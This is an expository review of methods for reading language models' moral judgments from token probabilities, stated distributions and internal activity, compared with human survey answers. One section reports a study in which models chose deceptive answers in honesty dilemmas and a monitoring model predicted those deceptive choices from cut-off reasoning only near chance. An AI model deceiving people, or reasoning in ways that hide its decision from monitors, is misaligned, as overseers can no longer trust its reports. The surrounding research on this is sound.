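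Reversing the rule for all negative questions wouldn't work either, because "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" nearly always meant "wrong" in English and usually meant the opposite in Chinese. For English questions like "Do you not agree?", the share of answers that followed the rule ranged from 1% to 50% across models. The safest course is to avoid negative questions or read the whole sentence.

### What agreement between the readouts leaves out

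On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", by an average of 0.22 on the response-bias scale of the previous section. A reading from one wording alone can therefore still be biased, even though the correlation for plain questions is 0.99. Averaging the two opposite wordings cancels this lean.

The stories range from harmless acts to serious violations, so any two sensible readouts will put them in a similar order. Across separate replies to plain questions, the first word and the free sentence had a median correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.50 after Huang and colleagues subtracted the models' average score for each story and each model's own mean. The first word is therefore much better at showing which acts models generally condemn than at showing how one model differs from the others.

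Still, some of those differences are stable across languages. With lettered statements, after the same subtraction, a model's profile was most similar to the same model's profile in another language in 39 of 48 cases, against about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases, possibly because 81% of the scores were at one end of the scale, which left little room for differences of degree.

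Asking for "yes" or "no" also hides indecision. The opening word gave a definite verdict in 99% of replies, but only 85% of free sentences did. In the rest, the model took both sides, set conditions, took no position or refused. For these cases, the yes-probability describes how the model chooses when the prompt rules out the answer it might otherwise give.

### Probabilities that the model writes out

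A model can also state a probability in words, and this can differ greatly from how often it gives each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

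The description was easy because the prompt contained the numbers, but the failure to sample is striking. For some targets, the raw scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14, so one was over a million times as probable as the other. A gap of 14 would become a 70/30 split only at a temperature of about 17, and the interface allowed at most 2.

A test on survey questions is more informative because the prompt did not give the answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as people with different backgrounds, 50 times for each combination of person and question. All 50 answers were the same in 57% of the combinations. They also compared GPT-4o's estimates with the real survey, measuring error as the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. The average error was 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once for the distribution of answers in the population,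 and 0.46 when they pooled the answers of 100 simulated people.

They used the same measure to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Tuning reduced the error in some cases, such as Llama's on a 70/30 split. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the error rose at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

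The later increases in error fit the earlier argument that rewards push probabilities towards 0 or 1. But the error had already risen during instruction tuning, which normally still uses log loss. That could happen if the example responses almost always give one kind of answer. Further training can also reduce the error. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), training a small Qwen model to follow stated probabilities lowered its median error on one set of opinion questions from 0.26 to 0.03.

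A written probability also has its own problems as a measure of confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which most of the confidence figures models wrote were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. A literature review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found written confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), the model rated its confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10 in every reply to one set of moral dilemmas, so the ratings were little use for telling hard dilemmas from easy ones.

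These findings conflict with the work that Wagner and Abend cited in favour of stated probabilities, perhaps partly because the studies asked models for different things. A model may be poor at stating how likely its own answer is to be right but good at estimating how people would answer. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that written opinion distributions matched people better than token probabilities or sequences of sampled answers did. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that written distributions did better than sampling for most general-purpose models. However, Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it described the distribution.

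*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of travel destinations, describes a single choice as the model's point estimate and a written distribution as its "probability beliefs". The term "probability beliefs" seems too strong, because a written distribution is another output that training shapes, and it may describe travellers in general rather than the model's own preference. Similarly, a model might, without contradiction, write that 70% of people would condemn an act and still answer "yes" every time somebody asks whether it is wrong.

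Rating scales let the first token express a degree of judgment. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas and read the probability of each digit for seven of its eight models. The whole distribution matters because an average of 4 can come from an even split between 1 and 7. Token probabilities were unavailable for the eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study estimated each distribution from 20 sampled replies. A rating with a 5% probability would be missing from such a sample about one time in three.

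### Averaging over chains of reasoning

In a reasoning model, the probability of "Yes" at the end of a chain of reasoning depends on that chain as well as on the question. To get the probability for the question alone, we have to average over the chains the model might produce:

p(yes | question) = Σ p(chain | question) p(yes | question, chain)

There are far too many possible chains to list, so in practice a researcher samples some and takes the mean. Suppose the diary question produces ten chains, of which seven end with a yes-probability of 0.99 and three with 0.01. The mean is

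(7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.696

or about 0.70, although every reading looks almost certain. The entropy within each chain is only 0.08 bits, while the entropy of the average is 0.89 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about which way the reasoning will go, and someone who read the token after one chain would miss it.

The average should use probabilities rather than log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of these ten readings would give 0.86, which is not how often the model says "yes". Log-odds helped remove a constant bias between two wordings, but the chains differ because they are random draws from one process.

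With only ten chains, the estimate also has a standard error of about 0.14, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.97. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 80 chains. When the final readings are this extreme, counting the written answers is almost as precise as averaging the probabilities, so a researcher who runs enough chains can still get a good estimate from a reasoning model that hides its token probabilities.

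In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with and without reasoning on dilemmas where being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would lose the employee a raise. The researchers read the probabilities of the letters A and B either straight after the dilemma or after the model had reasoned about it. The immediate probabilities favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, and reasoning generally made the models more honest. The immediate probabilities can therefore differ systematically from the answer after reasoning.

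High probabilities at the end of a chain didn't reflect one-sided arguments either. Yuan and colleagues found that a Gemma model gave its final choice a probability above 0.9, even though many of its chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons. They also cut off the chains before the decision appeared and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini was correct about 97% of the time for honest decisions but only 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is close to chance.

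When the researchers sampled five chains for each dilemma, deceptive answers changed far more often than honest ones. They think this is because deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the network's internal space. Some of the difference would appear even without such regions. If every chain had an 80% chance of ending in honesty, resampling would change a deceptive first answer 80% of the time and an honest one only 20% of the time. The resampling result alone is therefore weak support for their explanation, but this doesn't refute it, since they also have evidence from the networks' internal activity.

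*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit reasoning made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

### A moral direction in BERT

Researchers have also looked for moral judgments in a network's internal activity rather than in its answers. In an early example, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and converted each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Then they found the direction along which the vectors varied most and used the position of any other phrase along it as that phrase's moral score.

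The scores correlated at 0.78 with the proportion of "yes" answers from 29 participants in a controlled study, and at 0.79 with the proportion from 234 people online. They also varied somewhat with context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants' answers gave it a score of 0.8.

The direction explained only about 26% of the variation among the chosen verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, it explained about 15%, and the scores correlated at best moderately with human answers. So part of the moral information came from the researchers' choice of clearly good and bad verbs. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief would require BERT to use this direction when it fills in a word, and the correlations did not show that it does.

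### Attention heads that serve every kind of judgment

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tests which internal components change a model's moral answers, and whether they are specific to morality. The study used 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", each paired with a worse version, in this case with "mocking" instead of "comforting". Other pairs involved manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or evidence. Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories.

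The score for a phrase adds up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracts those of 14 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad":

S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

This reduces the problem of synonyms, but S depends on the answer mass as well as the verdict. Suppose positive words are three times as probable as negative ones. If the 28 words have a total probability of 0.04, S is 0.02, and if the total is 0.60, S is 0.30. The positive words' share of the total, which is equivalent to the yes-probability, is 0.75 in both cases.

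The answer mass was often low when the phrase ended in "is" without "morally". To raise it, Liga and colleagues put two sentences before the phrase, one calling sunny beach weather good and the other calling a flat tire bad. In Llama 3.2 1B, this increased the probability on evaluative words from 2–16% to 31–63%. The sentences work much like two balanced demonstrations, except that neither contains a moral verdict. They might still favour negative words, since "bad" always comes last. Liga and colleagues mostly compare the scores of the two phrases in a pair, which cancels any bias that affects both equally.

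Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded the change in S. They repeated this for every head to measure each one's share of the total effect. In every model, they picked ten heads using one set of moral and neutral pairs, then tested those heads on new pairs.

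The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the others.

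The heads also affected scores for sentences that the team did not write. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. This is good evidence that the models use these heads to judge the scenarios, although more than half of the difference remained without them.

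The result may not fully apply to the probability of "yes", because the models were completing sentences with evaluative words, and even the instruction-tuned ones did so outside their usual chat format. When the models chose between two phrases labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on the other pairs. Two ways of reading a model's judgment can therefore give the same answer and still depend partly on different components.

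### Whether the output is a moral opinion

If the same heads judge cruelty, bad manners and a careless plan, a high probability of "wrong" may largely reflect a general sense that something is bad. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found a related confusion when models rated sentences separately for morality and grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77, and gave a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. Moral value distorted its grammar ratings, but its moral ratings were almost unrelated to grammar and had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The closed models in the study did not have this problem with grammar, although some did when rating economic value.

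The models seem to distinguish moral matters from other kinds. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of" after five examples, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on other pairs. The verdict therefore contains some specifically moral information, but its measured effect is small.

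The output could still be a moral opinion even if the model produces it with shared components. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment, but people have moral opinions either way. A better test is whether the answer responds to morally relevant differences. Liga and colleagues compared pairs such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening one's own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models' answers differed more between the good and bad versions when the consequences fell on other people than when they fell on the person acting. No combination clearly showed the opposite.

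These experiments give some support to calling the output a moral evaluation, at least for simple cases, but they don't show that a yes-probability of 0.7 means the model is 70% confident. They identified components that push an answer towards "good" or "bad", but not an internal degree of certainty. Evidence for one would be an internal quantity that predicts the yes-probability for new questions. Altering that quantity should also change the yes-probability, and the quantity should have the same relation to the answer when the model replies with a letter or a sentence.

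## Comparing the yes-probability with what people answer

Consistency tests show whether a model's answers fit together, but not whether they resemble what people would say. Testing that requires putting the same question to a group of people and comparing the model's yes-probability with the human yes-share, the fraction of the group who answer "yes". Suppose 25 people judge whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary and 15 say "yes", so the human yes-share is 0.60, while the model's yes-probability is 0.95. Both figures favour "yes", but the model's does so much more strongly, and the common measures differ in how they treat that gap.

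### Four ways to score one answer

Let p be the yes-probability and h the human yes-share. The absolute error is the distance between them:

absolute error = |p − h|

For the diary question it is 0.35. Cross-entropy is the same average log loss that pretraining minimises, with h in place of the frequency of "yes" in text:

cross-entropy = −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)

This comes to 1.23, compared with a minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.60. A constant yes-probability of 0.50 always scores 0.69.

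Three-way agreement sorts both numbers into "yes" (above 0.6), "no" (below 0.4) and "ambiguous" (everything else), then counts the questions on which the two categories match. The table scores several possible models on the diary question, which people have placed just inside the ambiguous range:

| Yes-probability | Absolute error | Cross-entropy | Category matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | Yes |
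| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.23 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.85 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.82 | No |

Cross-entropy is slightly higher for the model at 0.99 than for the one at 0.05, so it favours the model on the wrong side. Three-way agreement doesn't measure how extreme a number is once it is outside the ambiguous range. If one more person had said "yes", the human yes-share would be 0.64 and the models at 0.95 and 0.99 would both count as agreeing. A model can reach 100% agreement with an error of nearly 0.40 on every question, so high agreement does not ensure calibration.

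Binned calibration error is the expected calibration error with the yes-probability in place of confidence and the human yes-share in place of accuracy:

binned calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) |mean p in bin b − mean h in bin b|

Suppose one bin contains the diary question and seven others, all with a yes-probability of 0.95, and that people unanimously answer "yes" to the other seven. The average human yes-share is (7 + 0.6) / 8 = 0.95, so the bin has no calibration error even though the yes-probability for the diary question is 0.35 too high.

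### The error of a small panel

With 25 answers, the human yes-share has a standard error of about 0.10 near an even split, which affects each measure differently.

The panel's sampling noise makes the absolute error larger. Even a model that gave the true population share for every such question would have an average absolute error of about 0.08 against panels of this size. Squared errors are easier to correct, because subtracting h(1 − h) / (n − 1) from each one removes the panel's noise on average. Here h is the share of the panel that answered yes, and n is the number of people on it.

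Cross-entropy has no such bias because it is linear in h, so the noise in h averages out over many questions. For a single question, though, that noise is multiplied by the size of the model's log-odds. At p = 0.95 the log-odds are 2.94, so the cross-entropy of 1.23 has a standard error of about 0.29.

The cut-offs make three-way agreement sensitive to who is on the panel. If the true share of "yes" answers is 0.60, about 42% of panels will put the question in the "yes" category, and most of the others will call it ambiguous. Even when the population is evenly split, 23% of panels will report a clear "yes" or "no".

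Binned calibration error averages over people and questions, which helps if there are many questions. If 60 questions are split into ten bins, each bin has only about six, and even a model that matched the population perfectly would have a binned error of roughly 0.03. With so few questions, it is better to use three or four bins or report the other measures.

### MoCa and two versions of GPT-3.5

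MoCa, by Nie and colleagues, made an early comparison of this kind. Besides the 62 moral stories, it includes 144 stories about causes, each with 25 human answers. In one, a boy climbs onto a merry-go-round horse that is already carrying a child, and the question is whether he caused it to break.

The most informative comparison is between two releases of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Nie and colleagues describe the earlier one as trained on instructions with supervised learning and the later one as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The last row of the table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a story with a clear human "yes" gets a higher yes-probability than one with a clear human "no". Guessing would score 0.50.

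| Measure | Moral, 002 | Moral, 003 | Causal, 002 | Causal, 003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way agreement | 32.3% | 20.2% | 37.8% | 41.3% |
| Absolute error | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Area under the curve | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

On moral stories, the absolute error rose from 0.30 to 0.51 and the cross-entropy more than tripled, to 2.61, which is what a model would get by giving people's answers a probability of about 7% each time. The ranking of the clear stories hardly changed. On causal stories, agreement and ranking both improved while absolute error and cross-entropy got worse, so someone who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the later model was more like people.

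The result fits the argument that training by reward pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, but it can't prove this, because two commercial releases may differ in other ways. A stronger bias towards "no" could also have raised the error on moral stories, and the study did not test for this by reversing the question.

No model agreed with people as often as a rule that calls every story ambiguous would. People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so this rule would give 47% agreement. The best model, GPT-4, reached 41.9%.

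The same prompt can improve some of these measures and worsen another. To find a better prompt, Nie and colleagues used a program that showed text-davinci-002 five answered stories, generated descriptions of the person who might have given those answers, and kept the description that best predicted them. For moral stories, it chose "James is a consequentialist." Adding this sentence to the prompt raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.74 to 0.63, but the area under the curve fell from 0.67 to 0.46. The model's answers were closer to people's on average, but its probabilities no longer separated the acts people accept from the acts they reject. A general shift towards "yes" would produce this pattern, because people gave a clear "yes" more than twice as often as a clear "no".

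The figures for chat models, which gave written labels, rest on less information. The researchers first sampled ten replies to each of a few stories at a high temperature, and the ten were always the same. They then collected one reply per story and recorded its probability as 1, or as 0.5 if the model said it was not sure. On a story that splits people evenly, any definite answer scored this way has an error of 0.50. GPT-4's average error of 0.31 therefore reflects the scoring rule as well as the model. Sampling a few stories also doesn't establish that its answers never vary.

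Nie and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a story matters. They took the average yes-share of stories with the feature and subtracted the average for stories without it. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but none of the models clearly shared this preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in judging an action less acceptable when the protagonist used physical force. A model's average yes-share can therefore be close to people's even if different features affect its answers.

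### Whether models change their answers when people do

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested those reactions by changing one morally relevant detail at a time. They started from 302 of the dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had written, each with one action that breaks a moral rule. Some versions spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, others describe the victims' suffering vividly, and others replace a stranger with a family member. For each version, 22 models gave 60 sampled answers across several wordings, with reasoning switched off.

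Newer models were more decisive than those of 2023, most of which were nearly undecided on the dilemmas. The median likelihood of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 0.5 in 19 of the 22 models, and it tended to be below 0.25 in the newer releases from most companies. Adding a contextual detail typically raised the likelihood by 0.05 to 0.15.

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 participants on 20 of the scenarios to compare the models with people. For each company, the table lists the model that agreed best with people on the original scenarios. The other columns show how well that model's shifts correlate with human shifts across the scenarios.

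| Model | Three-way agreement | Benefits | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The highest agreement, 0.65, is 13 of 20 scenarios, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.82. That interval is too wide to rank GPT-4o mini above Claude Sonnet 4.5 with any confidence. A model that always takes a side also has a limited maximum score, because it must disagree on every scenario that divides people.

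People reacted most to family ties, with an average shift of 0.122, and least to stated benefits, at 0.083, while most models reacted more to the benefits than to anything else. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on the original scenarios does not imply human-like reactions to context. Their main example is OpenHermes, which has the lowest agreement and the two highest correlations in the table. Their conclusion is plausible, but the survey is too small to settle it, because with 20 scenarios a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only three of the 18 in the table do.

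### Real dilemmas and the pull of the majority

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, based on 1,618 dilemmas posted on the Reddit forum where users judge whether a narrator was in the wrong. The dataset includes 51,776 individual verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the proportions that called the behaviour acceptable.

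The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was slightly smaller, 0.22, for a pool of models that took turns answering. All of them came close to people's answers when 90% or more of the commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool, because the models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

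We would expect this pattern from any decisive model, even one that always favored the majority's answer. If a model puts all its probability on that answer, the gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The finding that models match people only under consensus therefore mostly reflects the models' decisiveness, rather than errors on hard cases.

The overall average is more worrying, because a constant probability of 0.5 would match the GPT models' average gap of about 0.25. This is because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly over levels of consensus from 50% to 100%. The constant would do well on the divided dilemmas and badly on the clear ones, while the models did the opposite.

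Some of the gap is noise or comes from the study's design. On an evenly divided dilemma, two samples of 32 verdicts differ by about 0.10 on average even if they come from the same distribution. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the posts, the team had GPT-4o mini retell each one in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. The commenters judged the original posts, so they may not have had quite the same details as the models.

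Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons models and people gave for their verdicts, sorting the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's.

### "Do you agree?" and "Would most people agree?"

All these comparisons treat an answer to "Is it wrong?" as a forecast of how people would answer. Asking both questions tests that assumption directly. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, did this with 4,407 everyday statements, few of them about ethics. They asked 35 models and 2,046 people whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would, and recorded the models' probabilities for "yes"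 and "no".

A model can answer differently when asked whether it agrees with a statement and whether most people would. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. On average, though, a model's two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings like this one.

So the two questions measure at least partly the same thing in these models. The models may answer "Do you agree?" by estimating what most people think, or they may have learned the majority's opinions and give them as their own. Either would produce the same result. The 10% figure compares only which answer is more probable, so a yes-probability that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 between the two questions would count as no change. The probabilities could therefore differ more than the answers do.

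The same test would be useful on disputed moral questions, where a model's answer could more easily differ from the majority's. If the yes-probability for "Is it wrong?" matched the human yes-share no better than the yes-probability for "Would most people say it is wrong?", that would be evidence against reading the first as a survey forecast. The second question has a limitation, because a forecaster who knows that 60% of people say "yes" should be nearly certain that most people do. Asking for the percentage avoids this problem.

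Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's yes-probability as the share of "yes" answers in an imaginary population. They combined the answers to both questions into a score for how far a statement counts as common sense, and compared these scores with those from real people. The correlation was at most 0.43. The human scores had a reliability of 0.60, partly because only about 23 people rated each statement. For example, the saying about success got 12 "yes" answers out of 21. The 95% interval for the share of "yes" answers is roughly 0.36 to 0.78, so it is unclear whether most people would answer "yes".

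### Fine-tuning on divided judgments

If models are too decisive, one remedy is to train them on the share of people who gave each answer. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tried this with three small models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. They used Scruples, an earlier dataset that contains pairs of actions, with online workers' choices of the less ethical one, and longer stories from Reddit. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a few-shot prompt, which they used mainly to set the answer format. The table shows cross-entropy on test questions before and after training.

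| Model | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved with training, but on the pairs two of the three models were still slightly worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which has a cross-entropy of 0.693. The gains on stories are larger for Llama and Zephyr. However, the researchers say they reduced the votes on each story to a majority label of right or wrong, so a better score there may reflect better prediction of the majority and not of how the votes split. BERT and RoBERTa, two older types of model, still had lower cross-entropy than all three.

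One of the paper's examples shows why cross-entropy needs careful interpretation. People had to say whether posting amateur work on a piano forum was less ethical than being angry at a boyfriend for his distrust, and 20% chose the piano post. Before training, Llama gave that answer a probability of 0.75, while the OpenAI model in the comparison gave it 0.002. Only the OpenAI model favored the majority's answer, and its absolute error was 0.20 against Llama's 0.55. But its cross-entropy works out to 1.25, slightly worse than Llama's 1.18, because it gave almost no probability to an answer that one person in five chose.

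### Sampling from human values

Russo and colleagues tried to restore disagreement without training the model further. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, first counts which values people mention when discussing dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For each verdict, it then draws a random set of values, weighted by those counts, and tells the model to reason with them. One run might stress honesty and the next compassion, so repeated runs can reach different verdicts.

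The abstract reports a 64.3% improvement in alignment, which the introduction describes as alignment with human values. The diversity of values rose by 13.1%. Verdicts may not improve as much as the match in values, since two people can both appeal to honesty and still disagree about the act. The method also needs explanations from the right population. Like few-shot prompting, it gives the model information about who is judging.

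Simpler descriptions of the judge worked less well. When Russo and colleagues told the models to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender, the results were slightly worse than those of the GPT models without such instructions.

### Asking for the distribution

A third approach is to ask the model directly how people's answers are distributed. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of asking, using 144 short moral scenarios and a survey of family values with nationally representative samples from 32 countries. For the scenarios, 727 Americans rated the morality of an act from −4 to +4.

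As a baseline, the researchers asked each model for a rating 500 times. In other prompts, they asked for either the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings or the proportion of people who would choose each rating. They used the mean and standard deviation to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. The table uses the same error measure as Jang and colleagues, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match people's.

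| Method | GPT-5, scenarios | Four-model average, scenarios | GPT-4.1, family values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate answers | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Stated proportions | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Average of the two stated distributions | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Direct questions roughly halved the error on the scenarios, and asking GPT-4.1 to state proportions cut its error on family values by three quarters. Qwen3 32B produced a usable set of proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, but it could usually give a mean and standard deviation.

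On the moral scenarios, the baseline prompt asks how ethical the act is without mentioning people, while the other prompts ask about a sample of human participants. Part of the improvement could therefore come from asking about people. The family-values comparison is better controlled, because its baseline told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant. The baseline's error there was still 0.52, so sampling one answer at a time seems to be a poor way to get a distribution from these models even when the question is about people.

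For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the human yes-share, h, and the standard deviation is √(h(1 − h)). Asking for both is therefore the same as asking what percentage of people would say "yes". Dillion and colleagues did not test token probabilities, but their results agree with the earlier finding that written distributions match people better.

Here too, ratings can correlate highly with people's and still have sizeable errors. GPT-5's own ratings correlated at 0.97 with average human ratings, but the typical error (the root mean square) was one point on the nine-point scale. When the researchers randomly split the human participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings differed by only 0.23 points.

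The models also predicted, to some extent, where people disagree. GPT-5 stated lower confidence for scenarios on which human ratings varied more (correlation −0.44), but its confidence was almost unrelated to the size of its own error (−0.02). Low stated confidence from GPT-5 is therefore better evidence that people disagree about a scenario than that the model is wrong about it.

### Whether the human share is the right target

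The reasons for comparing models with people are mostly practical. Disputed moral questions have no answer key, but a survey at least produces a number that others can check. Nguyen and colleagues go furthest by defining common sense as what people agree on, so they need no separate standard of truth. Russo and colleagues add that people seek advice mainly on hard cases, where they may benefit from learning that others disagree. A model that reports a 60/40 split as near-certainty hides that disagreement from them.

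The main objection is that a popular answer can be wrong. Nie and colleagues say it is unclear whether models should match human participants, because people's moral intuitions contain known biases. In their data, people were more accepting of harm when the person who caused it was also saving themselves, while GPT-4 and some other models leaned towards actions that benefit others. Nie and colleagues suggest we may want this leaning in a machine that has no life to lose, but it would count as an error in a score based on the share of people who gave each answer.

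A second objection is that people in different countries answer differently. In the family-values survey, the mean squared error of GPT-4.1's predicted averages was 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. Llama 3.3 70B did best on India, with an error of 0.15 against GPT-4.1's 0.34. Which model seems closer to human answers therefore depends on where the survey was done. Pooling countries doesn't solve this. If 90% of people in one country and 30% in another say "yes", a pooled share of 60% describes neither country, and weighting the countries by population would change it.

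Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions on what a model should do with moral dilemmas: decline to answer, apply rules consistently, or weigh the circumstances as people do. The share of people who answer yes is a natural target for the model's yes-probability only under the third position. They point out that this position doesn't settle whose sensitivities the model should copy.

Even with better sampling, the share of people who answer yes would not measure how sure each person is. If everyone thinks an act is probably wrong but has doubts, the share is 1.00. If 60% are certain that it is wrong and 40% are certain that it isn't, the share is 0.60. A model that was 60% confident would match the second group's share, although nobody in that group is 60% confident. Testing the yes-probability as a degree of belief would require comparing it with how confident people say they are, which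 none of these studies did.

I think both sides are right about different claims. The share of people who answer yes is a good standard for judging whether a model can forecast a particular population's answers, provided that the researcher names the population and asks about it in the question, but it is a poor standard for judging whether the model's moral judgment is correct. On the diary question, a yes-probability of 0.95 is a bad forecast for a panel that split 60 to 40, but the split doesn't establish whether reading the diary is wrong.
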